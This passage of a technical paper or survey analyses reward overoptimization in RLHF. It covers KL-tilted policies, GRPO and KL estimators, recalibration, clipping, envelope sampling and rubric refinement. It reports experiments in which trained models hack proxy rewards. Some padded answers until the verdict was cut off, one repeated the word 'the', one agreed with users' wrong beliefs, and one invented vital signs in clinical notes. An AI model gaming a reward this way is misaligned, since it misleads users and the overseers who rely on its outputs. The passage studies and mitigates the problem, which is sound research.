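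The same experiments test the covariance formula for the slope of the gold curve. Under an exact tilt, a small change in the reward should change the average of any quantity in proportion to that quantity's within-prompt covariance with the reward change. Across 54 runs from six partly trained policies, the predicted direction was correct in all 20 cases where it was the same for every starting policy, and the predictions explained 82% of the standardized change after 200 steps. The 20 cases exclude two of the eight reward edits, under which answers grew until many hit the length limit.

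The forecast failed sooner for gold reward. Over the first 30 steps it ranked the edits well, with rank correlations of 0.89 for their effect on gold reward and 0.94 for their effect on the gap between proxy and gold. By step 200, the ranking of the controlled edits had reversed, but the ranking of three real upgrades to the reward model had not. A reversal doesn't prove drift, because the covariance also changes along an exact tilt.

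GRPO, an algorithm widely used to train reasoning models, also changes the strength of the tilt, by an amount that depends on the prompt. It draws a group of answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) proves that, for large groups and without clipping, the target of each update is the reference policy tilted by this standardized reward. The strength on a given prompt is therefore 1/(βσ), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the current policy. With β = 0.02, the strength is 50 on a prompt where σ = 1 and 500 where σ = 0.1.

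On each prompt this is still an exact tilt, but its strength differs between prompts, so a gold curve averaged at a common λ doesn't describe the result. The strength also changes during training. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) notes that a policy that concentrates on one output has a smaller σ, which reduces the effective weight of the KL penalty.

Whether training follows the tilted curve also depends on how the code implements the KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares ways to estimate this penalty from samples. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the sampled text. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but differentiating it as a separate term in the loss gives an average gradient of zero. A run configured the second way therefore has no KL penalty on average, even if its KL coefficient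 is nonzero.

GRPO often uses another estimate of the KL divergence in the loss, ρ − log ρ − 1 with ρ = π0/π. When the samples come from the current policy, the average gradient of this estimate equals the gradient of KL(π0‖π), which swaps the two policies. The fixed point then multiplies base probabilities by β/(c − A), where A is the standardized reward and c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal scores still get equal factors, so true reward is still a weighted average of m, but the weights are no longer exponential.

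### Policies after long training

Training would end at these fixed points if the network could represent every policy and the run were long enough. A real run can be far from an exact tilt, as the RLOO runs in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, show. After 600 steps with β = 0.005, the Qwen-based policies were 112 and 119 nats from their starting point, and the Llama-based policies were 179 and 261 nats from theirs.

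Going by the figures for the Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy, proxy reward rose by roughly two standard deviations of the reference scores. If scores on a single prompt were normal with half that standard deviation, an exact tilt would produce this rise with a KL divergence of 8 nats. A thin upper tail would increase the required divergence, but probably not to over 100 nats. Most of the policy's KL divergence must then have come from changes that the proxy gain didn't require, which could include considerable drift.

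A comparison at low KL divergence hints at its direction. Wang and colleagues calculated what share of the proxy gain had no matching gold gain at 4 nats, for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n from the same base policies.

| Policy | Proxy | Share under reinforcement learning | Share under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Qwen | Llama | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.45 | 0.37 |
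| Llama | Llama | 0.17 | 0.34 |

For the Qwen policy with the Llama proxy, each unit of proxy reward came with 1.14 units of gold reward under reinforcement learning and 0.72 under best-of-n. Best-of-n has no drift, so early training may have improved the answers at a given proxy score. This evidence is weak because best-of-n gains more proxy reward at 4 nats and so covers a different stretch of m. The training runs also moved so fast that the values at 4 nats had to be interpolated between checkpoints ten steps apart.

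Later in training, the policies learned behaviors that selection from the base policy doesn't produce. For the Qwen policy and proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the excess of proxy over gold reward by step 600, up from −20% at step 100. Under best-of-n, formatting accounted for none of the excess. This shows that trained outputs differ from selected ones, but the comparison doesn't match outputs by proxy score. The plateau in gold reward after step 370 could reflect a plateau in m, or a rising m combined with growing negative drift.

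One could measure the drift directly by comparing each output of the trained policy with base-policy outputs for the same prompt whose proxy scores fall in a narrow band around its own. The drift is the trained output's gold reward minus the average gold reward of its matched base outputs, averaged over all trained outputs. For the final checkpoints, this might take tens of thousands of base outputs per prompt, because a gain of four within-prompt standard deviations corresponds to about one normal draw in 30,000. Early checkpoints would need far fewer.

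In two other experiments the proxy's fault is known, so the shape of m is easier to guess. Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO, using a reward model's score as the true reward. The proxy was that score plus a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They used an adaptive KL coefficient to hold KL divergence near a target, so no single λ applies to the run. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than normal. Later it filled its answers with the word, and proxy reward passed one billion.

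This confirms that PPO can find and exploit such a bonus despite a KL penalty. It doesn't test whether PPO follows the tilted curve, since Kwa and colleagues report sample texts and proxy values but no curve of true reward. Text made up largely of "the" is bad, so m is almost certainly low at the highest scores and an exact tilt would fail too. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on hyperparameters and that limiting the size of rewards would have prevented it.

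The second experiment, in *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), used GRPO to train the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on legal questions. The proxy counted case citations, legal jargon and words. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%. The proxy score kept rising with length past the 256-token limit, so answers grew until the limit cut off their final line, which contained the yes or no. The share of answers with a readable verdict fell from 90% to 11%.

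Here the regression alone might explain the fall. Long answers from the untrained model would hit the same limit and lose their verdicts too, so m probably drops at the highest proxy scores. An easy check would be to score a batch of the untrained model's answers and calculate accuracy at each proxy score, but Sahoo and Shenk don't report one. They also don't yet know whether the trained model would give a verdict under a higher limit. If it wouldn't, it has learned to avoid answering, and some of the fall could be drift.

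The size of the fall also depends on how true reward is defined. If a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, the figures for accuracy and readable verdicts imply a fall from 0.10 to 0.03. During training, this signed reward stayed nearly flat while the proxy rose.

With a pass/fail reward, an exact tilt multiplies the odds of passing by exp(λ) on every prompt. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by a variant of GRPO. On prompts that didn't specify positions, people found a correct image among three from the original model about as often as the trained model produced a correct one in a single try. On prompts that specified positions, such as one object left of another, people found a correct image among eight from the original model for 52% of prompts, while a single image from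 the trained model was correct for 92%.

A single tilt could produce this pattern, even though the effect seems to differ between kinds of prompt. Multiplying the odds of success by 100 raises a 30% success rate to 98%, which a perfect judge would match by choosing from about 11 draws. The same tilt raises a 1% success rate to 50%, which would take the judge about 70 draws. The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the original failed to solve in 128 attempts. The original solved half of these when given 1,024 attempts, so on at least that half, training made rare successes common, as a tilt would.

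## Can a change to the proxy remove the fall?

Changing the proxy can remove the fall if the developer knows the regression curve m. Scoring each output by m(U) instead of U gives a gold curve that never falls. Rescaling or capping the score requires less knowledge but achieves less. Using m(U) is difficult in practice because m is hardest to estimate at the high scores, which matter most under strong tilting.

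### Recalibrating the score

Call the new proxy W = m(U). Outputs with W = w may come from several old scores, but the average true reward at each of those scores is w, so

E0[V | W = w] = w.

The average true reward at each score of the new proxy equals that score, so expected true reward equals expected proxy reward at every tilting strength. As tilting strengthens, both rise at the rate Var_λ(W) and approach the highest value of m.

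No other policy based on the proxy alone does better on the KL-penalized objective. Take any policy of the form π(y) = π0(y)·g(U(y)), where g is a nonnegative function. Outputs with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so E_π[V] = E_π[m(U)] and

E_π[V] − β·KL(π‖π0) = E_π[m(U)] − β·KL(π‖π0).

The right-hand side is the standard training objective with m(U) as the proxy. The tilt by m(U) maximizes this objective over all policies. Since the tilt has the form π0·g(U), it is the best policy of that form, and any other falls short by β times its KL divergence from the tilt. A policy can do better only by distinguishing between outputs with the same proxy score, which requires information that U doesn't contain.

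In the three-score example, with base probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and mean true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, recalibration gives the top score the same value as the bottom one, and the gold curve becomes

G(λ) = 0.09·exp(λ) / (0.91 + 0.09·exp(λ)).

With the recalibrated proxy, true reward rises toward 1 as the KL divergence approaches log(1/0.09), or 2.41 nats. With the original proxy, true reward never exceeds 0.322, so even a developer who stopped at the peak would miss most of the available gain. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a constrained form of PPO that stops in this way. At β = 1/2, the objective E[V] − β·KL is −0.14 for the original tilt, 0.09 for the base policy and 0.23 for the recalibrated tilt.

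### Rescaling

Suppose a developer replaces U with h(U), where h is strictly increasing. The scores keep their order, so the regression m takes the same values in the same order. If m is lower at the top score than at its peak, the gold curve still ends below that peak.

Rescaling can still change how high true reward gets before it falls. If we lower the top score in the example from 2 to 1.1, each unit of λ multiplies the odds of a top score against a score of 1 by only 1.1 instead of 2.7. True reward then peaks at 0.82 instead of 0.32, at λ ≈ 6.2 and 2.2 nats. It still falls to zero after that, but much more slowly as λ increases.

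Two papers from 2024 rescale rewards before KL-regularized training. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* takes the log of a sigmoid of the reward, so that scores flatten at the top. Its training runs needed smaller KL coefficients to reach the same KL divergence, as expected when high scores are closer together. *InfAlign* replaces each score with its rank among base-policy outputs for the same prompt, then transforms the rank. Its experiments suggest that using ranks reduces reward hacking.

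### Clipping

Clipping replaces U with min(U, c), so all outputs that score c or more tie for the top. As λ grows, the policy approaches the base policy restricted to those outputs, and true reward approaches

E0[V | U ≥ c].

The KL divergence approaches but never exceeds −log P0(U ≥ c). Clipping the three-score proxy at 1 merges the top two scores into a group with an average true reward of 0.09/0.10 = 0.9.

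| Tilting strength λ | G, original proxy | G, clipped at 1 | G, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.406 | 0.422 |
| 3 | 0.268 | 0.622 | 0.665 |
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.849 | 0.936 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.900 | 1 |

Clipping does almost as well as recalibration here, and the developer only needs to know where to clip. But when the highest scores are informative, clipping limits how much tilting can raise true reward. If the mean true rewards were 0, 0.5 and 1, tilting on the original proxy would bring true reward up to 1, while tilting on the clipped one would bring it only to 0.55.

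The policy at the end of the clipped curve is a quantilizer, which picks at random among the base policy's good-enough outputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the appeal of this with a heap of apples in which only one is rotten, so a random choice is probably safe. Clipping gives a similar guarantee at every λ, because it never multiplies an output's probability by more than 1/P0(U ≥ c). If the clip leaves the top 1% of outputs tied and one output in a million is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 will be disastrous after tilting. *Embedded Agency* also warns that tightening the threshold can seem to improve results until it suddenly fails. In the example, moving the clip from 1 to 2 lowers the final true reward from 0.9 to zero.

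Raising the clip point c slightly removes the outputs that score exactly c from the top group, which raises the group's average true reward only if those outputs have a lower average than the rest of the group. If m has a single peak and starts below the base average, the best c is where m(c) = E0[V | U ≥ c]. This c is lower than the proxy score at which m peaks.

Isotonic regression finds this point automatically. When m has a single peak, the fit follows m up to the best c and stays flat after that. In the three-score example, the fitted values are 0, 0.9 and 0.9, which match the clipped proxy up to a constant factor.

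Tilting by the isotonic fit m̂ is also optimal among policies that weight higher scores at least as heavily as lower ones. For any nondecreasing g, the least-squares fit satisfies E0[(m(U) − m̂(U))·g(U)] ≤ 0, with equality when g depends only on m̂. So the true reward of any such policy π is at most E_π[m̂(U)], and the tilt by m̂ attains this bound. Optimality then follows by the same argument as for recalibration. The isotonic fit cannot show a decline, which is a drawback when testing for overoptimization but does no harm when the fit serves as the new proxy.

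*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses isotonic regression to convert a language model's ratings into estimates of true quality, for evaluating systems rather than training them. It recommends first combining the rating with other features, such as response length, because model judges often favor long answers regardless of quality. In training, such a feature could separate good outputs from bad ones with the same rating, which no function of the rating alone can do.

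### Bounded rewards in training

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared several of these changes by using PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. Their own method, Preference as Reward, subtracts a reference answer's score from the reward and applies a sigmoid, so the result lies between 0 and 1. After one pass through the training prompts, they measured how often a model judge preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the policy it started from, adjusting for answer length.

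| Reward given to PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference answer | 70.8% |

Standardizing is a linear rescaling, so for an exact tilt it would only change the tilting strength. The failure of clipping is more surprising, because a lower fixed ceiling on the reward did reduce reward hacking in another experiment. The difference is probably that the ceiling here rises with the running mean as the policy improves.

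Rescaling by the minimum and maximum is also linear, and it worked well at first. But its win rate fell during a second pass through the prompts, while the sigmoid's stayed high. The KL coefficient was only 0.005, so an exact tilt would have been extremely strong with any of these rewards. The results therefore probably depend a good deal on how quickly and stably PPO changed the policy. Fu and colleagues make the related argument that very large rewards make it harder to train the critic, the network that PPO uses to predict future reward.

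The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama 3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores, and it also fell with the sigmoid, to about 0.62. With Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than the sigmoid (0.84 against 0.81). Fu and colleagues add that the sigmoid has only a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main advantage is a longer period in which stopping training gives a good model.

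They also compared the reward model's implied probability that an answer beats the reference with the actual win rate. The two agreed fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, and less well above that. This comparison uses outputs of partly trained policies, so it suggests where m flattens or starts to fall but doesn't measure m.

### Finding the errors that matter

A developer who labels random base-policy outputs learns little about the highest scores. In the three-score example, a random sample of 50 outputs has a 60% chance of including none with the top score. Even ranking outputs is difficult near the top. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a reward that depends on an output's estimated rank among base-policy samples and is steepest at high ranks. In one setting, the standard deviation of the estimated reward is 2.6% of the reward's range for a median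 output and 18% for one at the 90th percentile. With 30 samples, an output at the 99th percentile has a 74% chance of beating them all, and so appearing better than every base-policy output.

Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs a developer should label before correcting a proxy. The developer draws outputs from some distribution ρ, labels them, uses the labels to turn U into a corrected reward r, and tilts by r. Define the regret as the amount by which this policy falls short of the tilt by V on the objective E[V] − β·KL. They prove that

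regret ≤ (λ/2)·C·Var_ρ(V − r).

The variance measures the remaining errors in r on samples from ρ. C is the largest factor by which any policy tilted by a mixture of r and V, from all r to all V, makes any output more likely than ρ does.

The proof starts from the fact that the regret equals β·KL(π_r‖π_V), where the subscripts show which reward tilts each policy. Write r_t = (1 − t)·r + t·V for the mixture. Differentiating the log of the normalizer twice along this path gives

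KL(π_r‖π_V) = λ²·∫ (1 − t)·Var_t(V − r) dt,

with t running from 0 to 1 and Var_t the variance under the policy tilted by r_t. Each of these variances is at most C·Var_ρ(V − r), and 1 − t integrates to one half.

If ρ is the base policy, C can be very large. In the example of rare overrated outputs, with ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, tilting by the uncorrected proxy at λ = 10 makes those outputs about 960 times as likely.

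Their solution, envelope sampling, uses every reward within a given distance of the proxy. It assigns each output the highest probability that tilting by any of these rewards would give that output, then rescales these values to sum to one. The resulting distribution minimizes the worst-case value of C. For the class of rewards they use, it is the proxy-optimized policy reweighted toward outputs that this policy rarely produces. One can sample from it by drawing outputs from that policy and rejecting some. The guarantee assumes that both V and r are within the chosen distance of U, and they acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify this.

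The paper counts the labels needed by treating the rare bad outputs as K equally likely ones and assuming that each label corrects only its own output. Under strong enough tilting, envelope sampling needs on the order of K·log K labels, and no other distribution can do fundamentally better. Base-policy sampling needs about 1/ε times as many. With K = 100 and ε = 0.001, the paper's bounds imply that 1,536 envelope samples find all the bad outputs with 95% probability, while 71,000 base-policy samples miss at least a dozen with the same probability.

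An experiment on sycophancy comes close to this model. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions by choosing between a correct answer and an incorrect one that the user had said they believed, and the proxy was designed to reward agreement. With only two answers, the tilt could be computed exactly. The base policy was wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting at λ = 4 raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the proxy with 256 labels from the base policy lowered the error rate only to 33.5%, while 256 envelope labels lowered it to 2.1%. Labelling every answer took an average of 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base policy.

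The second experiment used a real training method, DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and the proxy was another model's rating of how complete each note was. That rating encouraged fabrication. In one visit the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note gave exact values, including blood pressure and heart rate, and received full marks. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true reward, and a related model rewrote the rating instructions after seeing eight labelled notes.

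| Policy | True reward | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Trained, labels from the base policy | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Trained, labels from the envelope | 0.658 | 1.0% |

The difference in true reward between the two trained policies was 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. The corrected proxy prevented a fall but produced almost no gain over the untrained model. The true reward also came from a model's scores, not a physician's.

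Labelling outputs of the proxy-optimized policy worked about as well as using envelope labels. After 64 updates, notes from policies trained this way had a true reward of 0.680, against 0.666 with envelope labels, and the interval for the difference included zero. In the sycophancy task, envelope labels were somewhat better, with 2.1% errors against 4.8%. Envelope labels had a clear advantage only in simulations where the proxy overrated several rare outputs by different amounts. In those simulations, the proxy-optimized policy mainly produced the most overrated output, so labelling its outputs exposed only one of the proxy's errors.

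Repeated rounds could expose the others one at a time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of retraining the reward model and optimizing against it. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement leveled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most reliable option. This makes sense for exact tilts, because continuing from the previous policy multiplies the old tilt by the new one, so the old proxy's errors remain in the result.

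### One correction for many prompts

Recalibration strictly requires a separate m for every prompt. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard prompt, true reward falls with the score on each prompt, but the pooled regression is the rising line 0.2 + 0.3u. Recalibrating with this line only rescales the proxy, so true reward still falls. The clinical correction could carry over to new transcripts because the rewritten instructions contained a general rule against inventing vital signs.

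Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-n selection for robot control in simulation. The robot's policy proposed 75 short action sequences, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored each one for safety and progress. As a correction, the researchers fitted new weights for the two scores, using the same weights for every task, and found little benefit.

When the faulty simulator made the robot arm respond too strongly, the new weights raised safe completions with soft best-of-n from 34 to 43 out of 50 in one group of tasks that involved avoiding people. But across 57 held-out cases with the same fault, the rate of safe completions barely changed, from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the new weights made both safety and completion worse.

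### Rubrics for the best outputs

Another way to correct high scores is to study strong outputs from other models, since the base policy rarely produces any. Zhang and colleagues take this approach because, in their theory, overoptimization comes from errors among the best outputs. A proxy trained directly on other models' outputs may learn those models' superficial habits, so the paper uses rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and the proxy reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets.

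GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt alone. It then compared two answers and added or refined criteria based on what distinguished them. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the repeated version, GPT-4.1 compared the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric in each round. The most diverse pool contained 16 answers per prompt from several strong models.

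Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each set of rubrics. GPT-4.1 then compared the results with answers from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. These are the win rates:

| Answers used to refine the rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
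| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The average true reward at each proxy score may explain why comparing great answers helps. All answers that meet every criterion share the top score, so under strong tilting the expected true reward approaches the average for that group. Adding a criterion that only the better of two top answers meets splits the group and raises the average at the new top score.

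The accuracy measurements only partly support this explanation. On pairs of stronger answers, the share the rubrics ranked correctly rose from 40.3% with the initial rubrics to 49.2% with four great pairs, counting ties as errors. But the share was slightly lower, at 47.9%, with diverse pairs, even though those rubrics gave the highest win rates. Accuracy on weaker answers also improved, from 66.2% to 69.8% with diverse pairs, which may explain some of the gain.

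In longer training on health and finance prompts, policies trained with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Policies trained with the repeatedly refined, diverse rubrics also declined, but much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which removes one source of disagreement between proxy and true reward that a real application would have.

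A rubric can also omit something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a medical model trained with a strong grader. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Judges from the same class of models preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't use the rubric. More accurate grading wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in the criteria.

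### Penalties for unfamiliar outputs

A developer can also lower the scores of outputs that look unusual, without labelling any. This changes which outputs share a score, and so changes m. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical outputs. They then subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from the reward. This error tends to be larger on unfamiliar outputs.

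A test of this penalty used best-of-n on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

A penalty on unfamiliar answers can't make a misleading score informative. On two harder test sets, choosing the most familiar answer with the penalty alone worked better than combining the penalty with the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy at n = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the combination and 22.1% with the penalty alone.
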